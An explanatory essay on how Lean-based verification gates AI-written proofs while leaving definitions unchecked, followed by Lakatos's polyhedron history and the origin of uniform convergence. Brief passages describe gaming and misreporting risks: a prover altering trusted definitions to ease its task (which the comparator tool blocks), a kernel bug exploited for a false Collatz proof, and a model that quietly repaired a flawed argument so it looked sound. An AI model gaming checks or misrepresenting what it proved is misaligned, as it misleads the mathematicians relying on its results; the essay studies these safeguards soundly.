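# Formal verification and changing definitions in AI-driven mathematics

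## What does it mean for an AI system to accept only formally checked steps?

Formal verification of mathematics means writing a proof in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. People or programs enter definitions, statements and proofs as code, and software called a proof assistant rejects any proof with a gap or an invalid step. The method is decades old, but for most of that time it was very slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 language models became able to read an ordinary mathematical paper and write the corresponding code themselves, a task called autoformalization. In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its systems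 had produced in 11 days.

Many AI systems for mathematics are now verification-gated pipelines, meaning they contain a proof assistant and keep a step, or a finished result, only if the proof assistant accepts it. This is useful because language models write false arguments as fluently as true ones, and the gate stops the false ones without anyone having to read them. But besides proving things, mathematicians also change their definitions, sometimes because of an awkward example and sometimes because a proof will not go through, and much progress has come that way. How far a verification-gated pipeline can help with such work depends on what exactly the gate tests.

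### Lean and its kernel

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most important proof assistant here, though others, such as Isabelle and Rocq, do the same job. Since 2017 Lean's users have built a shared library, Mathlib, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Further proofs can use anything in Mathlib. Contributors review each other's additions before they go in, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) treats the library as something like the gold standard for Lean proofs.

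Lean is based on type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is itself a type, and the expressions of that type are its proofs. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has a particular type, which a computer can do by applying a short list of rules.

Hardly anyone writes out such expressions by hand for a serious theorem. The author, human or machine, writes tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "finish this by linear arithmetic", and Lean turns them into one long expression, the proof term. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks only the proof term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains that tactics therefore don't need to be trusted, since a faulty one can at worst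 produce a term that the kernel rejects. Likewise, a language model can make many bad guesses without making the accepted proofs less reliable.

*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) stresses that an accepted result is conditional, meaning that the formal statement follows from the given definitions, axioms and hypotheses.

### One problem through the loop

*OProver* (2026) is a useful example of how a pipeline works because it includes failed attempts along with their repairs. The system, from the research group M-A-P, is no longer among the strongest, but its loop of attempt and repair is typical. One example in the paper is a problem from the 1986 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, which asks for the largest value of x³ − 3x over all real x with x⁴ + 36 ≤ 13x². The solution takes a few lines on paper. The condition factors as (x² − 4)(x²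 − 9) ≤ 0, so x² lies between 4 and 9, and the largest value is 18, at x = 3.

Lean first needs a formal statement of the problem. This one defines S as the set of real numbers that meet the condition and f as the function, and asserts that 18 is the maximum value of f on S. The formal statement therefore already contains the number that the competition asked for. OProver's language model receives the statement and a few proofs of similar theorems that Lean has already accepted, then writes an attempted proof.

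The first attempt derived x ≤ 3 and left the rest to automatic arithmetic. Lean rejected it because `linarith`, a tactic that looks for a contradiction among linear inequalities, failed to find one. The model then received its attempt and the raw error message, and tried again. It renamed the variable y, first proved 4 ≤ y² ≤ 9, and then treated y ≥ 2 and y ≤ −2 as separate cases, which the arithmetic tactics could handle. The second attempt is not yet a proof of the theorem, because it still ends in `sorry`, the Lean keyword that marks a gap. The missing part is the easier half, showing that some x in S gives 18.

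The claim in the first attempt was true, but Lean rejected the proof because a tactic failed to find the algebra. The condition x ≤ 3 is enough, because x³ − 3x − 18 = (x − 3)(x² + 3x + 6) and the quadratic factor is always positive. An error message from Lean shows that a given text is not a proof, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

At round t, the model works from the statement s, the retrieved proofs Rₜ, its previous attempt pₜ₋₁ and Lean's feedback fₜ₋₁. The loop stops when Lean accepts an attempt or the rounds run out. In the reinforcement-learning stage of training, an attempt earns a reward only if Lean accepts it. The statement and the definitions in it stay the same however often the proof fails.

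A person or a program first has to write s. Some pipelines run a similar loop over the statement. *Sage* (2026) sends a draft statement back for correction when Lean cannot compile it, and adds a second signal for whether the draft preserves the meaning of the original text. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes a "semi-autoformalization" in which a human guides the definitions and statements. Taylor, a mathematician who had hardly programmed before, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that AI systems had formalized his papers correctly.

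A formal proof that passes the checker also doesn't show that the written argument it started from was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 a wrong argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives the wrong value at x = 0; the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might well have concluded that the written argument was sound.

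### How a definition gets in

Lean's kernel checks theorems and definitions in the same way. *Declarations*, a chapter of the guide for writers of checkers, explains that each has a type and a value, and that the kernel works out the type of the value and compares it with the type the author gave. For a theorem, the type is the claim and the value is the proof, so a theorem that passes this check is proved. For a definition, the type gives only the kind of thing being defined. For example, a property of natural numbers has the type "something that yields a statement for each natural number", and any well-formed condition on a natural number n has that type.

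The system accepts a theorem only with a proof, but it accepts any definition that is well formed. The names in the definition must exist and its types must match. The Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* explains that a recursive function must also provably terminate, unless its author makes it opaque to the kernel. Nothing tests whether the definition is suitable, and it is hard to see what such a test could be, since the kernel has nothing to compare the definition with.

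Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a Lean definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, stating that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. The definition compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's claim concerns only positive whole numbers, a condition the code leaves out. Lean has not accepted a falsehood, because the code names the statement without asserting it. But no proof of it will ever compile, and a pipeline with this as its fixed statement would use all its rounds trying to prove something false. To prevent such mistakes, *AIProver* (2026), a system for autoformalization, instructs its model to decide at the outset which kind of number a statement concerns, since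 a statement about the wrong kind can pass Lean's type check and still be unfaithful to the original claim.

This mistake is relatively harmless, because a good prover will keep failing and someone will eventually check the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more harmful, because no repeated failure prompts anyone to look. If the code had required a, b and c to be positive but had covered only exponents divisible by 4, the checker would have accepted a proof of a case that Fermat himself settled, under the name FermatsLastTheorem.

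Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, gives a subtler toy example, in which a library defines IsPrime to mean "prime and greater than 3". One can then correctly prove in the library that every number satisfying IsPrime leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 on division by 6. Anyone who reads IsPrime as simply "prime" will wrongly conclude that this also holds for 2 and 3, and the misreading can spread through everything that builds on the definition. Guu calls the accumulation of such unexamined definitions "semantic debt".

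The extreme case is a definition that nothing satisfies. With Mathlib loaded, one can write:

```
def Wedged (n : ℕ) : Prop := 4 < n ∧ n < 5

theorem wedged_prime (n : ℕ) (h : Wedged n) : Nat.Prime n := by
  unfold Wedged at h
  omega
```

Suppose a natural number is defined as wedged if it is larger than 4 and smaller than 5. No such number exists, but Lean still compiles the definition, and its kernel accepts a proof that every wedged number is prime. The proof uses `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to find the contradiction in the hypothesis that n is wedged, and anything follows from a contradiction. Much the same proof shows that every wedged number is even, and that every wedged number is odd. Mathematicians call these theorems vacuously true because no number meets the definition. The contradiction is obvious in this example, but a research definition may combine a dozen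 conditions from different parts of a subject, and it may take a page of work to notice that two of them conflict. Proving that at least one object meets the definition rules this out. Lean can check such a proof but does not require one.

People who build libraries know this and test their definitions. Gusakov and Watt's *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) describes how a definition often reaches Mathlib only after long trial and error, in which contributors prove standard theorems about the candidates and discard the unwieldy ones. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) describes AI-written definitions as one of the main points of failure in current systems and proposes a similar test for them.

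The amount to test varies greatly between theorems. The correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only positive integers, addition, powers and equality, which Guu notes a reader can inspect quickly. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs far more. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in October 2026. By Buzzard's count, the definitions that matter for reading the statement take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since an error in the definition of one of the groups would probably have made the classification false and so unprovable. For a new theorem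 about a new notion, there is no earlier belief to rely on, so a proof is much weaker evidence that the statement is right.

### How far to trust the kernel

All of this assumes that the kernel accepts no false theorem, but in July 2026 it accepted one. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. (The conjecture is that if one starts from any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd, one always reaches 1.) On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), published on 1 August, explains that for certain nested data types the kernel discarded some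 parameters before checking them, so an ill-formed expression there could go undetected.

Kumar's proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. The version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that a newer version no longer had. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), the original author of Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He likened the practice to towing a spare car that then breaks down as well. De Moura's postmortem, two days later, contains something close to a reply. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and the search found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These mistakes came from deliberate probes, not from wrong theorems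 in circulation, so Paulson's remark may still be historically true. But they support the reason for having a second checker, which is that programs by different people seldom share a bug.

Lean has since added more checkers. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced in October that version 4.35 comes with four extra kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them. One of these, con-leche, has been proved correct in the sense that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out false theorems if set theory is consistent. This assurance is mildly circular because the official kernel checked the correctness proof, and a fault in the compiler underneath con-leche could still cause errors. Breitner (2026), the creator of con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis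 that appeared in November. He adds that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without instructions to do so. After these changes, a false proof that gets past every kernel is a much smaller worry than a correct proof of a statement that somebody has misread.

### Valid proofs and right definitions

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates two questions: whether a theorem has a valid proof, and what its statement means. Lean can determine whether the proof is valid, even when the prover is untrustworthy. In such cases, which include AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the statements without proofs, and the AI system submits a file with the proofs. Comparator checks that the statements and all the definitions they depend on match, that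 every kernel in use accepts the proofs, and that the proofs use no unauthorised axioms. A prover therefore cannot alter a trusted definition to make its task easier. The challenge file has no comparable safeguard, so its author has to get it right. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) regard the year's mass output of automated proofs as pollution, and in *The Industrialization of Noise* they put specification first among their three objections.

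A definition may fail to express what its author intended, as with Fermat and the zeros. This is misformalization, and a better translation fixes it. But a definition may also express the author's intention exactly, and the intention may need to change. Mathematicians once commonly counted 1 as a prime number. Under that definition, 6 factors into primes as both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so prime factorisation is not unique unless the theorem makes an exception for 1. Excluding 1 from the primes removes the need for the exception. Lean would accept either definition. Under the older one, it would reject every proof of unique factorisation without the exception, but this would not show whether to change the theorem or the definition.

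## How did counterexamples change the definition of a polyhedron?

During the nineteenth century, mathematicians changed their definition of a polyhedron several times, mostly because of arguments over one short formula. A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this episode the best-known case study of how definitions change. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is the first part of a four-part article written as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. The pupils take positions that real mathematicians had taken, and Lakatos identifies those mathematicians in footnotes. A book version followed in 1976.

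### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

In 1750 Leonhard Euler wanted to classify polyhedra. Polygons are easy to classify, since one only has to count their sides. For polyhedra it is not enough to count faces, because a cube and a pyramid on a five-sided base both have six. Euler therefore counted vertices (corners) and edges too, and he had to introduce a word for "edge", since the existing term meant the side of a polygon. He noticed that the numbers of vertices V, edges E and faces F satisfy

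V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a five-sided base gives 6 − 10 + 6 = 2. Euler tried prisms, pyramids and other solids and had no doubt that the formula was general, though he admitted at first that he could not prove it. A century earlier, Descartes had made two statements that together imply the formula, but he thought in terms of angles and faces and never combined them.

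Augustin-Louis Cauchy presented a proof in 1811. Lakatos retells it with a surface made of thin rubber:

1. Flattening. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. V and E stay the same and F falls by one, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. The cube now gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Triangulation. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals and gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
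3. Removal. Take triangles away from the outside, one at a time. Each removal costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and neither changes the total. At the end a single triangle is left, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

As late as 1890 Ernest de Jonquières wrote that this proof should have ended all doubt. But the removal step is wrong as stated. Lakatos's pupils take triangles off the flattened cube in a bad order, and the eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex, which leaves two separate triangles and a total of 2. Cauchy assumed without proof that a good order always exists. Lakatos credits H. Reichardt with first proving this, in 1941. Lakatos calls such a counterexample local but not global, because it refutes a step of the proof but not the formula, which the cube still satisfies. The remedy is a better proof of the same statement. OProver also searched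 for one when Lean rejected its first attempt at the Putnam problem.

### Solids that break the formula

Other solids do refute Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. Simon Lhuilier published several in 1812–13. He got the idea for one from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had grown inside other, translucent ones. A cube with a cubical hollow has the same structure. Its surface consists of two separate cubes, each contributing 2, so V − E + F = 4.

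Lhuilier also found the picture frame. A square frame with mitred corners, whose front and back each have four sloping panels, has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces: the eight panels, four outer sides and four inner sides. Vertices minus edges plus faces is therefore 0. Johannes Kepler had already described the small stellated dodecahedron in 1619, calling it an urchin. Its faces are 12 five-pointed stars that pass through one another, and Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that the formula fails for it.

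The table gives the counts for these solids and for three others from the dialogue.

| Object | V | E | F | V − E + F | Where Cauchy's proof breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubical hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | Flattening: one of the two surfaces stays closed |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Flattening: the tunnel remains |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 | Flattening: the stars do not form a sphere-like surface |
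| Two tetrahedra that share one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Flattening: one tetrahedron stays closed |
| Small cube on top of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Triangulation: one diagonal does not split a ring-shaped face |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Triangulation: there are no vertices to join |

### Changing the definition or the count

One response to a counterexample is to give up the formula, as the pupil Gamma demands. Most nineteenth-century mathematicians responded in other ways, which Lakatos sorts into several methods.

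In monster-barring, a mathematician responds to a counterexample by declaring that it was never a polyhedron. The dialogue gives a sequence of such definitions. In 1794, Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron as a solid bounded by plane faces, which lets in the hollow cube. Redefining it as a connected surface excludes the hollow cube but not the two tetrahedra that share an edge. August Möbius's definition excludes them by adding that exactly two polygons meet at every edge and that one can travel from any face to any other without passing through a vertex. The urchin still qualifies, so the next definition requires that the edges of a polygon meet only at its vertices. To exclude the frame, Jonquières required that every point lie on some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. No plane through a point in the frame's tunnel does this. Lakatos suspects that this condition also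 excludes some harmless dented solids.

Mathematicians responded to counterexamples by narrowing the definition of "polyhedron" while keeping the theorem's wording, "for all polyhedra, V − E + F = 2". They did not check which step of the proof had failed. In 1860 Richard Baltzer took this approach as far as possible by suggesting that only solids satisfying the formula be called polyhedra. This makes the theorem true by definition, and Lean would accept a one-line proof because the conclusion is already among the hypotheses.

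Late in the dialogue, the pupil Pi makes a good case for the barrers, arguing that they were the ones who kept the old concept. Legendre had ordinary solids in mind but wrote a definition that covered far more, and his critics then applied the formula to objects that neither he nor Euler had meant. If Pi is right, Legendre's definition resembles a misformalization, which a stricter definition corrects. The alternative is that the frame is a real polyhedron and the old concept was too narrow. It is hard to choose between these readings because nobody had needed to decide whether a frame counted as a polyhedron before the counterexamples appeared.

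Monster-adjustment keeps the definition and the theorem but changes the way of counting faces, edges and vertices. Jonquières saw the urchin as a solid with 60 ordinary triangular faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Ludwig Matthiessen had earlier dealt with the small cube on top of a larger one by finding "hidden" edges in the ring-shaped face around its base. Two such edges split the ring into two faces, and 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. Every step of Cauchy's proof then works, because a better-behaved object has replaced the awkward one. Poinsot seems to have changed his mind in this way. In 1809 he presented star polyhedra as exceptions to the formula, but in 1858 he wrote that it held for all polyhedra, including these. Both counts of the urchin are correct, and Lakatos's pupil Alpha asks why mathematicians should accept only the count that suits the theorem.

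### Changing the theorem

Exception-barring means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the theorem to exclude them. Lhuilier listed three kinds of exception: solids with cavities, with tunnels and with ring-shaped faces. He and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, thought the list complete, but twenty years later Friedrich Hessel noticed the joined tetrahedra. A safer approach is to restrict the theorem to a class with no known counterexamples, such as the convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. All three steps of Cauchy's proof work for these. However, convexity has little to do with why the proof works, and the restriction unnecessarily excludes solids that satisfy the formula, such as a cube with a small dent.

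Lakatos prefers what he calls lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step that failed and making exactly that step a condition of the theorem. The flattening step fails for the frame, so a polyhedron is called simple if it can be stretched flat after losing one face. The small cube on the larger one is simple, but the triangulation step fails for it, so a face is called simply connected if every diagonal cuts it in two. The revised theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for any simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected. The proof is unchanged, and the theorem now covers the objects for which the proof works.

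"Simple" in this sense is what Lakatos calls a proof-generated concept. It excludes the frame, which counted as a polyhedron, but includes some objects that did not. A globe with a political map drawn on it is not a polyhedron in the old sense, because its faces are curved, but every step of Cauchy's proof works on it. The formula therefore holds for the countries, provided none surrounds another, as Italy surrounds San Marino. Cauchy did not see this because he pictured a rigid surface.

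Different proofs give different concepts of a polyhedron. Legendre's proof requires a point inside the solid from which all the faces can be projected onto a sphere without overlap, and Gergonne's requires a face through which one could see the whole interior. Lakatos treated the proofs by Cauchy, Legendre and Gergonne as three theorems about three classes of objects, whereas textbooks presented them as three proofs of one theorem. Cauchy's class is wider than the other two.

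The method requires some judgment. When the cylinder comes up as a counterexample, Gamma says that any condition that excludes it will do. Lambda answers that one could then require a polyhedron to have at least 17 edges, which would exclude the cylinder but also the cube. Lambda wants a condition that comes from the proof, and it is hard to see how a proof checker could enforce that. Given correct proofs, Lean would accept the theorem for convex polyhedra, for Legendre's class and for Cauchy's, without ranking them.

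The cylinder also exposes a problem with the definition of a simply connected face. It has three faces (a top, a bottom and a curved jacket) and two circular edges. It is simple, because the rest stretches flat once the bottom is removed. A face is simply connected if every diagonal cuts it in two. The cylinder's faces have no vertices and therefore no diagonals, so they meet this condition vacuously, like the theorems about wedged numbers. Yet V − E + F is 1 instead of 2. Alpha protests that the condition always implied that at least one diagonal exists. But a triangle has no diagonals either, so Alpha's repair would exclude the tetrahedron. The class later requires instead that edges end in vertices.

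A proof checker would have exposed the missing clause even if nobody had proposed the cylinder as a counterexample, because nobody could have completed a formal proof of the triangulation step for faces without vertices. A routine test that the tetrahedron satisfies the definition would have exposed the flaw in Alpha's repair, but neither check would have shown the class which clause to add.

### From tunnels to the genus

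All these methods start from the formula V − E + F = 2. The pupil Zeta asks why 2 in particular should matter, when the original question was how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron.

When two polyhedra that satisfy Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, are glued together along one face each, the two glued faces disappear. The edges and vertices around them merge in equal numbers, so they cancel in the total, which is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If the two solids instead meet at two places, like two halves of a ring, they form a picture frame. Four faces disappear, and the total is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Attaching a third solid to the frame at two places lowers the total to −2. The same construction therefore explains why the frame violates the formula and produces an unlimited number of other counterexamples whose totals are known in advance.

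The number of handles that a closed surface has is now called its genus, g. A sphere has genus 0, a ring or frame has genus 1, and for any connected closed surface that one can build in this way

V − E + F = 2 − 2g,

as long as no face is ring-shaped. One can also find g by cutting. The pupil Rho imagines a frame of soft clay and slices through one of its bars. The cut adds two faces and equal numbers of edges and vertices, so the total rises by 2, and what remains is an ordinary solid with total 2. The total before the cut was therefore 0. In general g is the number of such cuts that one needs before the solid has no tunnels left.

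Lhuilier's formula, V − E + F = 2(C − T + 1) + P, already included tunnels. C is the number of cavities, T the number of tunnels and P the number of inner outlines on the faces. The formula gives the right totals for the hollow cube and the frame, but "tunnel" has no clear meaning once tunnels branch. A Y-shaped passage through a cube, with three openings, might count as one tunnel, two or three. Two cuts remove the passage, so the drilled cube has genus 2. Lakatos stresses that mathematicians replaced "tunnel" with the new concept while trying to prove and refute Lhuilier's formula, not by analysing the word more carefully.

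The genus also explains the urchin. If we treat its 12 stars as pentagons joined along their edges, and ignore that they pass through one another, they form a closed surface with 2 − 2g = −6, so g = 4.

### Homology

The genus still does not cover the hollow cube, whose surface is in two pieces, or the joined tetrahedra, which do not form a proper surface. Henri Poincaré's work in the 1890s led to homology, a theory that covers both. It describes a shape by counting the loops and shells in it that are not the boundary of anything.

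A loop is a route along the edges that returns to its start. On a cube, every loop is the outline of some patch of faces. On the frame, some loops are not, such as one that runs around the hole and one that goes through the hole and back around a bar. The Betti number b₀ is the number of separate pieces in the shape. The Betti number b₁ is the number of independent loops that are not outlines, where independent means that no loop can be made by combining the others. The Betti number b₂ is the number of separate spaces the faces enclose.

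These numbers determine Euler's total, and the argument is short. A connected network without loops has one edge fewer than it has vertices, and every further edge creates one new independent loop, so a network in b₀ pieces has E − V + b₀ independent loops. Each face has an outline, but for every closed shell one outline is redundant, because it can be put together from the others. That leaves F − b₂ independent outlines. Therefore b₁ = (E − V + b₀) − (F − b₂), or

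V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

The cube has 12 − 8 + 1 = 5 independent loops and 6 − 1 = 5 independent outlines, so b₁ = 0 and the total is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The frame has 17 loops and 15 outlines, so b₁ = 2 and the total is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. For the hollow cube the total is 2 − 0 + 2 = 4, and for the tetrahedra that share an edge it is 1 − 0 + 2 = 3. Solids that Jonquières and Möbius had excluded by definition are now ordinary examples.

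### Lakatos's case against formalism

Lakatos wrote all this to attack the view he called "formalist", which identifies mathematics with formal systems. In such systems, proofs are sequences of formulas and definitions are convenient abbreviations that one could in principle do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that his targets also included logicism and intuitionism, two rival schools on the foundations of mathematics. He complained that on the formalist view "there is no history of mathematics proper", because most of what mathematicians did before they had formal systems does not count as mathematics. The view also has no place for concepts that start out vague and become precise during a debate.

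He also argued that in a formal theory one can discover two kinds of answers: those a machine could compute in finite time, such as whether a supposed proof is a proof, and those that can be found only through insight and luck. He thought real mathematics had a third way of working, in which counterexamples and failed proofs give reasons to change a claim or a concept. Changing a concept also changes the language. "All polyhedra satisfy the formula" and "the frame does not" are compatible while "polyhedron" has its old meaning, and conflict only once the word covers frames. Pi and Gamma conclude that no single fixed language can model the growth of knowledge.

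The finished text doesn't show this trial and error. Lakatos complains that a well-known geometry book by David Hilbert and Stephan Cohn-Vossen repeats Möbius's cumbersome definition without mentioning the joined tetrahedra it was meant to exclude, so readers can only accept or reject it without knowing the reason for it. Definitions in Mathlib can seem just as unexplained, because the code contains only the resulting version.

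Lakatos wrote the article in 1958–59, before proof assistants existed, to criticize a philosophy of mathematics. Some of his argument still applies to these tools. A pipeline like OProver's, which fixes the statement in advance, works within one language in his sense. But in Lean, a person or program can edit the definitions and run the checker again. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) sets out to formalize three of his methods, monster-barring, exception-barring and lemma-incorporation, and treats barred monsters as objects removed from the domain under discussion. This weakens the claim that formal logic cannot describe such moves, although describing a move formally does not give a reason to make it.

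### Is the history accurate, and did homology settle the matter?

Lakatos acknowledges that events did not happen in the order his dialogue gives. He calls it a "rationally reconstructed" history and gives the real history in footnotes, which often contradict the pupils. Lhuilier did not know Cauchy's proof when he compiled his exceptions. The dialogue places Möbius's 1865 definition after one from an 1890 paper. The pupil Pi claims that the earliest concept of a polyhedron was narrow, but Lakatos admits in a footnote that this is historically false, since Kepler described star polyhedra in 1619. Most importantly, by Lakatos's own account, mathematicians in the early nineteenth century almost never used the method he recommends, which is to go from a counterexample back to the proof to see which step it broke.

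Lakatos's joking answer, that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions", is a weak defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more serious one, which he developed later for the history of science. A rational reconstruction tries to present an episode as a series of reasonable responses to a problem, and whatever cannot be explained this way needs another kind of explanation, such as politics or psychology. Read this way, the dialogue shows that a counterexample and a proof can together give good reasons for a new definition, but it is poor evidence that mathematicians usually arrive at their definitions like that.

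*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) grants that Euler's formula picked out a worthwhile class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere, and that a good change in which properties count as central is worth celebrating. It objects that Lakatos credits such changes to his method of proofs and refutations. Lakatos's own footnotes give the objection some support. The idea of simply and multiply connected regions came from Bernhard Riemann's 1851 work on functions of a complex variable, and J. C. Becker used it in 1869 to count ring-shaped faces. A defender can reply that Cauchy's proof had relied on the same property forty years before Riemann, without a name for it. Both seem partly right, because the proof shows where a concept is missing and another subject may supply it.

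Another objection is that none of this matters any more, because formal mathematics has removed whatever confusion there was in 1812. Homology has exact definitions, and the formula with Betti numbers is a theorem whose proof a machine can check.

Homology answers a question about shapes in general, and it did not show that any of the old definitions of a polyhedron was right. Its own definitions involve choices like those of the mathematicians who redefined polyhedra to exclude counterexamples. Homology builds shapes from cells, and a two-dimensional cell must be a deformed disc. The joined tetrahedra meet this condition, but a ring-shaped face does not. It must first be cut open with an extra edge, much as Matthiessen did, and the small cube on the larger one then gives 16 − 25 + 11 = 2.

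A theorem gives a good reason for this choice. With disc-shaped cells, the total depends only on the shape, however one divides it up. If one allows ring-shaped faces, the same shape can give 3 or 2, depending on whether one draws the extra edge. Lean could check a proof of the theorem, but it could not show that a number with this property is the one to look for. Lhuilier, who was working from crystals, instead wanted a formula for the faces he could see, including the ring-shaped ones.

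## How are new definitions justified, and how much of that can be proved?

Some of the reasons mathematicians have for introducing a definition are theorems, as with the disc-shaped cells of homology, and a proof assistant can check those theorems. How much of the case for a definition the theorems cover depends on the kind of reason. Four kinds are common: a proof needs the definition, rival definitions turn out to be equivalent, a wider definition recovers the old cases, or the definition turns out to be useful later.

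### A proof needs the definition

Uniform convergence, a basic notion of analysis, is probably the clearest example of a definition that came out of a proof. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite value at every point, their sum is continuous too. (Roughly, a continuous function is one whose graph has no jumps.) Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, retells the story and notes that Cauchy already knew a counterexample without recognising it as one. It was the series

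sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

from Joseph Fourier's 1807 memoir on heat. Each term is a smooth wave, but the sum is a sawtooth, which climbs in a straight line and then drops abruptly. Nobody protested until 1826, when Niels Henrik Abel mentioned such "exceptions" and restricted himself to power series, where he could prove what he needed. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's argument and found the gap.

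The powers x, x², x³ and so on show the problem more simply. For each x from 0 up to but not including 1, the powers shrink to 0, but the speed depends on x. Getting xⁿ below 0.1 takes n = 22 at x = 0.9, 230 at x = 0.99 and 2302 at x = 0.999. However large n is, xⁿ is still above 0.1 for some x closer to 1, so no single n works for every x. Mathematicians call convergence at each x separately pointwise convergence. They call convergence uniform when, for any tolerance, a single n works for every x.

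If we include x = 1, where every power equals 1, the limit of xⁿ is 0 for x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. Since xⁿ is the sum of the first n terms of x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …, this series is another counterexample to Cauchy's theorem.

In modern notation, let sₙ be the sum of the first n terms and f the limit. Cauchy had to show that f(y) is close to f(x) whenever y is close to x, and the argument splits the difference into three parts:

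|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|.

The last part is small for large n because the series converges at x. The middle part is small when y is close to x because sₙ is continuous. The part |f(y) − sₙ(y)| also seems to be small for large n, because the series converges at y. But if each part has to be below 0.1 for the powers at x = 1, then yⁿ has to be above 0.9, because the middle part is 1 − yⁿ, and also below 0.1, because |f(y) − sₙ(y)| is yⁿ.

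In Lean the proof would stop at |f(y) − sₙ(y)|. It has to fix n first, then decide how close y must be (which depends on sₙ), and only then take an arbitrary y. Convergence at y supplies a number N beyond which the error at y is small. But this N depends on y, and nothing ensures that the n already chosen is at least as large. The author would be left with the goal N ≤ n and no way to prove it. The two kinds of convergence differ only in where N comes:

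```
∀ ε > 0, ∀ x, ∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, |f x - s n x| < ε   -- pointwise
∀ ε > 0, ∃ N, ∀ x, ∀ n ≥ N, |f x - s n x| < ε   -- uniform
```

In words, the pointwise line begins "for every tolerance ε and every x there is an N", so N may depend on x. In the uniform line, one N must work for every x, and with that hypothesis the proof goes through. The goal Lean could not close is therefore a fairly direct hint about the missing condition, and much more informative than a failed arithmetic tactic.

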